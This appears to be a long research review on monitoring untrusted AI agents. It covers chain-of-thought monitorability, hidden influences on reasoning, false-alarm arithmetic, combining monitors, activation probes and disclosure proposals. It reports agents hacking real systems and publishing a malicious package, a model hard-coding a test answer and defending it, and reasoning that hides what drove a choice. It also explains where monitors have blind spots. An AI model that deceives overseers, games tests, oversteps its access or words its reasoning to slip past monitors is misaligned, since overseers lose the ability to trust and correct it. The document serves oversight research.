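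### Influences that nobody asked the model to hide

A model's reasoning can leave out an important influence on its answer even when nothing has encouraged the model to hide it. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested this with seven reasoning models. They added to each task a detail that should not have affected the answer but often did. In one version of the task, they told the model to act on the detail and conceal doing so, and in the other they included the detail without any instruction about it. For example, a user choosing a flight might remark in passing that people had criticized one airline's labor practices.

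The monitor, based on GPT-5, read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a part. These are the shares of changed answers, or of significantly shifted ratings, for which it detected the influence:

| Task | Told to use the detail and conceal it | Not told anything about it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings, such as of job applicants | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | about 19% |
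| Choosing a code library | 94% | 93% |

Models instructed to conceal an influence usually revealed it, often by discussing the instructions. Without such instructions, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four settings. In many of the missed cases, the model explained its choice entirely by relevant factors. For example, a model might switch airlines after the remark about labor practices but write only about price and departure times.

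This camouflage was unintentional. It worked even though Duzan and Stickland told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, an advantage it would rarely have in practice. The monitor's verdicts matched those of human readers in 88% of 120 cases, so its misreadings probably explain only a small part of the gap.

The multiple-choice result depends heavily on the model. The hidden influence was that the correct answers to the example questions were always in the same position. The monitor detected this influence in 75% of the changed answers from Grok 3 Mini but in only 5% of those from the other six models. Some answers to hard questions may have changed by chance, in which case the monitor was right not to flag them.

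On the measure Guan and colleagues use, the versions without instructions scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81. Duzan and Stickland put the overall score in the OpenAI evaluations at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so three of their four settings are much harder to monitor. Some of the settings are more worrying than others. It is unfair for an irrelevant detail to change an applicant's rating, but a user who mentions an airline's labor practices may well want the model to consider them. None of the four settings involves sabotage, so a 16% detection rate for everyday choices doesn't mean a monitor would miss 84% of attempts to do serious damage.

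When Duzan and Stickland added the kind of general instruction a developer might use to reduce bias, detection fell from 16% to 5% for everyday choices and from 57% to 25% for ratings. Yet the irrelevant detail still changed the models' everyday choices almost as often as before. Like Google's accidental penalty, the instruction affected what the models wrote more than what they did. To check whether such an instruction has reduced bias, a developer should compare the model's decisions with and without the irrelevant detail, and not rely on how impartial the reasoning sounds.

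### When the model has to reason to act

Detection improved when a model had to work out a detail before the detail could influence it. Duzan and Stickland split the remark about an airline into linked facts scattered through the prompt. One company operated the airline, another handled its ground services, and the second company treated its workers badly. The model had to connect these facts to link the airline to the bad treatment, and it usually did so in writing.

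For everyday choices, this raised detection from 12% to 51%. The starting figure is lower than 16% because only some of the details could be turned into chains. The gain was largest for Claude Opus 4.5 (6% to 76%) and negligible for Grok 3 Mini (31% to 33%). In the coding setting, where detection was already high, the chains made no real difference.

This supports the common argument that written reasoning can be trusted because a model can't easily hide reasoning it needs to write down. Planning complicated sabotage might require pages of reasoning, while falsely reporting that a task is finished requires none. But the monitor missed about half of the changed choices in the first setting, even when it could read the chains of thought.

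More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Chains of six links were long enough to make most of the models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed chains of 15. If later models can connect even more facts without writing anything, more of their decisions will leave no trace in their written reasoning. The evidence from the Claude models is less certain because Anthropic provides only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out influences that the full text mentioned.

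### What the answer leaves out

A monitor that can't read a model's reasoning may have to rely on the final answer, which often omits influences that the reasoning mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a claim to have obtained the answer key without authorization. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

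| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in 33%. In 39% of cases where the hint came from a professor, models mentioned it in their reasoning but not in their answer. That rose to 63% when the hint came from the stolen answer key. The rate varied more between models than between these hints, from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

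Much of this is probably brevity rather than concealment. In the most common pattern, the model reasoned at length and then gave only the letter of its answer, which leaves out all of the reasoning. Reasoning thousands of words long is also much more likely to contain a word such as "source" or "pattern" by chance.

An answer that includes a justification can be more misleading than one that gives only a letter. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported one option. It then chose the option in the hint instead and justified it by saying that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on the catheter. This explanation appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Someone who saw only the answer would read a plausible medical argument and have no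 reason to suspect that the model had chosen the option because of a hint.

Young's 88% and the 16% that Duzan and Stickland found for everyday choices measure different things. Young's hints openly recommended an answer, and any related word counted as a mention, even if the model was rejecting the hint. Duzan and Stickland used details that were easy to overlook, and their monitor had to conclude that the detail had affected the choice. A monitor that searches for words would therefore make a model's reasoning seem more revealing than it is.

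Asking a model about its answer afterwards can recover some of what its original reasoning left out. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor both the old and new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Giving the monitor just the model's reply to the follow-up question, without the new reasoning, helped less. This fits Young's result, since models in both experiments disclosed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

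### How well models can control their reasoning

A model that knew about its monitor might try to write reasoning that would pass. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, suggests that most models would do this badly. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

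Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. These results are reassuring because the most capable agents tend to reason at length and to have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

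Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made reasoning much less informative so far, either. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest training runs. In both, it rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in the middle of one run. Neither run put direct pressure on the reasoning, which is the important difference from Google's accident.

A model's ability to follow style instructions is only a rough proxy for its ability to hide a bad intention. A model that has to write thousands of words in lowercase could slip on any of them, whereas hiding an intention may require leaving out only one thought. Avoiding certain words is more like concealment, but those words were central to the problem the model was solving, and an incriminating remark may not be.

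A model's low control over its reasoning also offers no protection when concealment isn't deliberate. In Google's training run, the penalty changed what the model wrote by default, so the model didn't need to be good at following instructions about its reasoning. The models in Duzan and Stickland's experiment weren't told to omit the details that influenced them, either. OpenAI itself warns that direct pressure on the reasoning could make models harder to monitor even if their control stays low.

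Some models may already have much better control than those OpenAI tested. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the same test than any current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Google's models generally score higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI has begun to publish the scores of its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but a low score for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

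## Designing the monitoring of a model that is not trusted

An operator who can't assume a model's good intentions has to plan for reasoning that sounds innocent, whatever the cause. Screening the training data doesn't remove this need, because data can pass item-by-item screening and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed. The monitoring therefore has to work even when the model's words are ordinary and harm is rare.

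### Rare harm and the number of alarms

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that reads the agents' text catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless actions, or about 10,000 a day, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 100 people working full time.

Suppose the agents' wording becomes more ordinary and the true positive rate halves to 45%. The monitor then catches four or five harmful actions a day instead of nine. The expected number of daily alarms falls only from 10,009 to 10,004, while the daily total typically varies by about 100 by chance. Even if nothing else changed, an operator who watched only the alarm count would need more than five years to distinguish this drop from chance variation. If reviewers checked every alarm, they would confirm fewer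 cases, but they could also confirm fewer because the agents were behaving better.

A second monitor can make up for much of the loss. Suppose it checks actions without reading the agents' explanations, has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The operator can treat an action as suspicious only if both monitors flag it, or if either one does.

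| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Caught once the text monitor falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 9.0 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| Action monitor alone | 8.0 | 10,000 | 8.0 |
| Both must flag | 7.2 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Either may flag | 9.8 | 19,900 | 8.9 |

Requiring both monitors to flag something before raising an alarm leaves few enough alarms for one or two people to review, but ordinary wording then halves the detection rate. Accepting a flag from either monitor still catches 89%, but produces twice as many alarms as one monitor alone. A reasonable compromise is to send anything that either monitor flags to a slower automatic check, and to send a person only what that check also flags.

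The gains shrink if the two monitors have the same blind spots. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two monitors miss 10% and 20% of harmful actions, they both miss 2% of them when their misses are independent and 8% when the correlation is 0.5. A rule that needs a flag from only one monitor then catches 92% of harmful actions instead of 98%. The same correlation between false alarms does more damage to a rule that needs flags from both, raising the number of false alarms from 100 to about 5,000.

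Monitors are likely to share blind spots if they read the same persuasive text or run on the same model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI built an extreme example for *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). Its model judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own transcripts that gave help with biological weapons. The result shows that a monitor's overall accuracy can hide a blind spot, but not how common such blind spots are, because the researchers trained the model to have this one.

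Real monitors can also have different blind spots. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through its auto mode monitor, which judges tool calls, and an offline monitor that also reads the model's reasoning.

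| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have caught the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes |

Each monitor did badly on a different incident, so acting on a flag from either one would probably have caught all three. Three incidents are too few to estimate how correlated the monitors' errors are. Acting on either flag would also raise many false alarms in this setting. Anthropic doesn't run auto mode's monitor during cybersecurity tests because it flags so much of the intended work.

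False alarms also accumulate over a long task. At 1% per action, an honest session of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Stopping every session at its first alarm would therefore stop most honest sessions of this length. If both monitors had to flag the same action, the chance of a false alarm during the session would be about 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. If the checks depend on one another, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Operators should measure false alarms per task, because that is the rate users experience.

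### What ordinary wording can change

The best second monitor relies on evidence that the agent's wording can't easily affect. Kinds of evidence differ in how easily wording affects them and in the resources they require.

| Evidence | What wording can change | What wording can't change | Cost of collecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The whole account | Whether the account is true | Almost none |
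| Reasoning | How openly it describes a plan | The need to write out some difficult steps | A second model must read long texts |
| Tool calls | Names, comments and descriptions | What the command does | Low, if the system already logs them |
| Effects on files and systems | How the agent reports them | What changed and where data went | Detailed logs and isolated systems |
| Patterns across sessions | How each session reads | Repeated targets, timing and connections | Long-term records, and delay |
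| Internal activations | The text that produces them | Some of what the model computes but doesn't write | Little computing, but access to the model |

A model's stated reasons are the weakest evidence on their own. In another FAR.AI demonstration, a model wrote a function that returned the answer to the one test it had been shown, and defended this as pragmatic. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, approved the function and repeated much of the argument, although its instructions included a warning about such answers. Stated reasons are more useful as claims to check. If a model writes that the user approved a deletion, the monitor can look for the approval in the user's messages.

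A model's reasoning can help or mislead the same monitor. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably have caught both incidents, using up to twice the compute. A large difference between the two scores would also be a good reason for a person to investigate.

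Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's was shorter and more often nearly empty. On one set of coding tasks, mildly euphemistic wording also contributed. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this wasn't necessarily deliberate.

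Astra also has far more control over its reasoning than the models in OpenAI's March study. When its reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), it followed instructions about how to write that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. An operator therefore has less reason to rely on the reasoning alone. Discarding it would still be a mistake, because monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

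### Tool calls and their effects

According to OpenAI's tests, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor work is much harder to detect this way, because a model that does badly on a safety evaluation may take the same actions whether it is holding back or lacks the ability.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that judge the agent's actions with monitors that judge the content of the conversation. It used about 6,200 transcripts of two kinds of misuse. In one, a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and in the other, a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. The action monitors reached AUCs of 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on malicious instructions. The content monitors fell to 0.52 on malicious instructions,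 barely above chance.

The figure is low because the harmless transcripts in that test also contained the malicious instruction, which the agent refused. A monitor that reacted to the instruction would flag harmless and harmful transcripts alike. The 0.99 may be somewhat inflated, because a refusal is easy to recognize if the agent announces it. The same language model wrote both the agents' replies and the simulated tool outputs, so real transcripts may be more varied.

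An alarm raised after stolen data has left the company can help an investigation but can't bring the data back, so a monitor's timing also matters. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. For malicious instructions, the median window was two messages long. When the request was split into parts, every monitor, even those with a high AUC, located the harm poorly.

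Effects are harder to disguise than commands, but a monitor may not have access to them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. No description of the upload could change the fact that those installations happened, but they took place on other organizations' computers. Anthropic suggests that its offline monitor had trouble with the research model's incident because the transcript alone gave little indication of harm.

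An operator can look for an earlier effect instead, such as an unexpected connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Traces of internet access also made a large search possible. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and found them in 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the four known incidents but no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access.

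### Patterns across many sessions

Pooling an account's sessions can recover some of the evidence that ordinary wording removes from each one. Suppose the million daily actions come from 10,000 accounts with 100 actions each, and ten of them each take one harmful action a day. If the text monitor catches 45% of harmful actions, an honest account gets about 30 false alarms in 30 days, while a harmful account gets about 43 alarms in total.

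If the operator reviews every account with at least 43 alarms, the list will contain about five of the ten harmful accounts and roughly 150 honest ones. About one account in 30 on the list is harmful, whereas only about one alarm in 2,200 was real. The method assumes that all honest accounts trigger false alarms at the same rate. If some do unusual but legitimate work, they will fill the list, as the earlier calculations about pooled text suggest. Pooling also takes a month, which makes it a poor defense against damage that happens at once.

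Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help it. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that simply saw more of the history still missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicion caught it. To keep such records, the operator must store users' activity for longer and link it across sessions, which reduces users' privacy and adds technical work.

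### Internal activations

A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize something in them, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that probes can need much less computation than a second language model because the model has already computed the activations, and describes a stress test with 1,000 probes running at once.

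In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model used as a monitor, and the work informed probes that Google has since deployed. The table compares a simple probe that averages over the whole input, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

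| Result | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks written into a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Like a naive Bayes filter, the averaging probe can have its score diluted, in this case by the rest of a very long input. The selected probe mostly avoids this by using the highest score from any short stretch of text, much as Jorgensen and colleagues scored parts of an email separately.

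Reading internal activations does not guarantee protection against camouflage, because wording can change activations too. When another model embedded the attacks in stories, the selected probe's miss rate rose from about 9% to 42%, a larger increase than for the language model. A check confirmed that the answers to these rewritten attacks would still be harmful.

A probe can still handle the easy cases. When Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts that the probe was uncertain about, the two monitors together had a lower error score than either alone, although the uncertainty in the scores was large. These probes examined users' requests, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect an agent's own misconduct.

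Gao's test on agents is less encouraging. One probe had an AUC of 0.922 for predicting whether a small open model would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases, it caught none of 38 harmful ones. The study had planned for at least 40 harmful cases, so Gao calls the evidence insufficient. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of harmful cases at the equivalent threshold. Even so, a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work at the strict thresholds needed when harm is rare.

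Setting such a threshold also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$, an operator needs at least

$$\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Real use should supply plenty of harmless cases, but harmful ones are scarce. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers therefore nearly always train probes on conversations written by a language model. As with phishing detectors, a probe might learn the habits of the model that wrote the examples.

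FAR.AI argues that activations could reveal knowledge that a model never puts into words. Anthropic found only weak evidence of this in the Mythos 5 incident, where activations suggested that some of the model's statements might be more confident than its internal state. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text it has read. A monitor that saw the same text could in principle do as well as a probe that reads the activations, so the probe's advantage is mostly practical.

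### Measuring what the monitor misses

Planting known cases would reveal that the text monitor's detection rate had fallen from 90% to 45%, which alarm volume couldn't show. The operator can run harmful actions in a copy of the system, where they can do no damage, and count how many the monitor flags. With 20 planted cases, the monitor should flag about 18 before the decline and about nine after it. Anthropic has used the same idea to test its audits of new models, by checking whether the audits would detect models deliberately built to carry out sabotage.

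If the planted cases all contain crude wording, the operator could measure a 90% catch rate while the monitor catches only half that share of real harm. The planted cases therefore need the paired wordings described earlier, for harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's test with the reasoning removed is a partial example. It showed what the monitor had missed, but it covered only harmful incidents, so we can't tell how many honest actions the monitor would flag without the reasoning. Pramod and colleagues add that any benchmark probably overestimates safety, because real attackers can try things its designers didn't think of.

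Chance can also distort these measurements. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revisits a test that had seemed to show a model becoming harder to monitor late in training. The model had largely stopped responding to the manipulation in the test, so many of the monitor's supposed misses were ordinary mistakes that the manipulation had not caused. The paper's new method uses 60% of the runs to choose questions where the manipulation has a clear effect and scores the monitor on the other 40%. Late in training, too few questions qualified to give a reliable score.

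A monitor also has to be running to catch harm. If a monitor with a 90% true positive rate covers only half of all actions, it catches 45% of the harm, the same share as when ordinary wording lowers its detection rate to 45%. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

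### Training and disclosure

Baker and colleagues' experiment and Google's accidental penalty showed why a developer shouldn't train a model to stop writing bad reasoning, and Davies and Bearman give the same warning. OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on reasoning, but this may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind to Astra, yet the model's control over its reasoning increased during training.

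Training can target conduct instead. Anthropic made some tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks designed to teach such boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This suggests that training for better conduct can also make reasoning less biased, though the test used only 12 scenarios and a language model did the scoring.

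Davies and Bearman's November 2026 proposal asks developers to publish five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can examine the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computed
- what share of harmful behavior the monitors miss
- how much the reasoning improves on monitoring actions alone

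For the last of these, they want results from monitors given only actions, only reasoning, or both, including a scenario with biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5. They also ask developers to explain any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use, because a published 90% is of little use if the production monitor gets less evidence or has a stricter threshold.

In the audit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully disclosed how much reasoning adds, but only partly disclosed the other four items. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. For planning, an operator would need the false positive rate at the threshold in use and the number of harmful cases used to calculate each detection rate.

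Disclosure makes a decline in monitorability visible but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway, citing its better behavior in alignment tests. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational damage may not be enough to make companies preserve monitorability.
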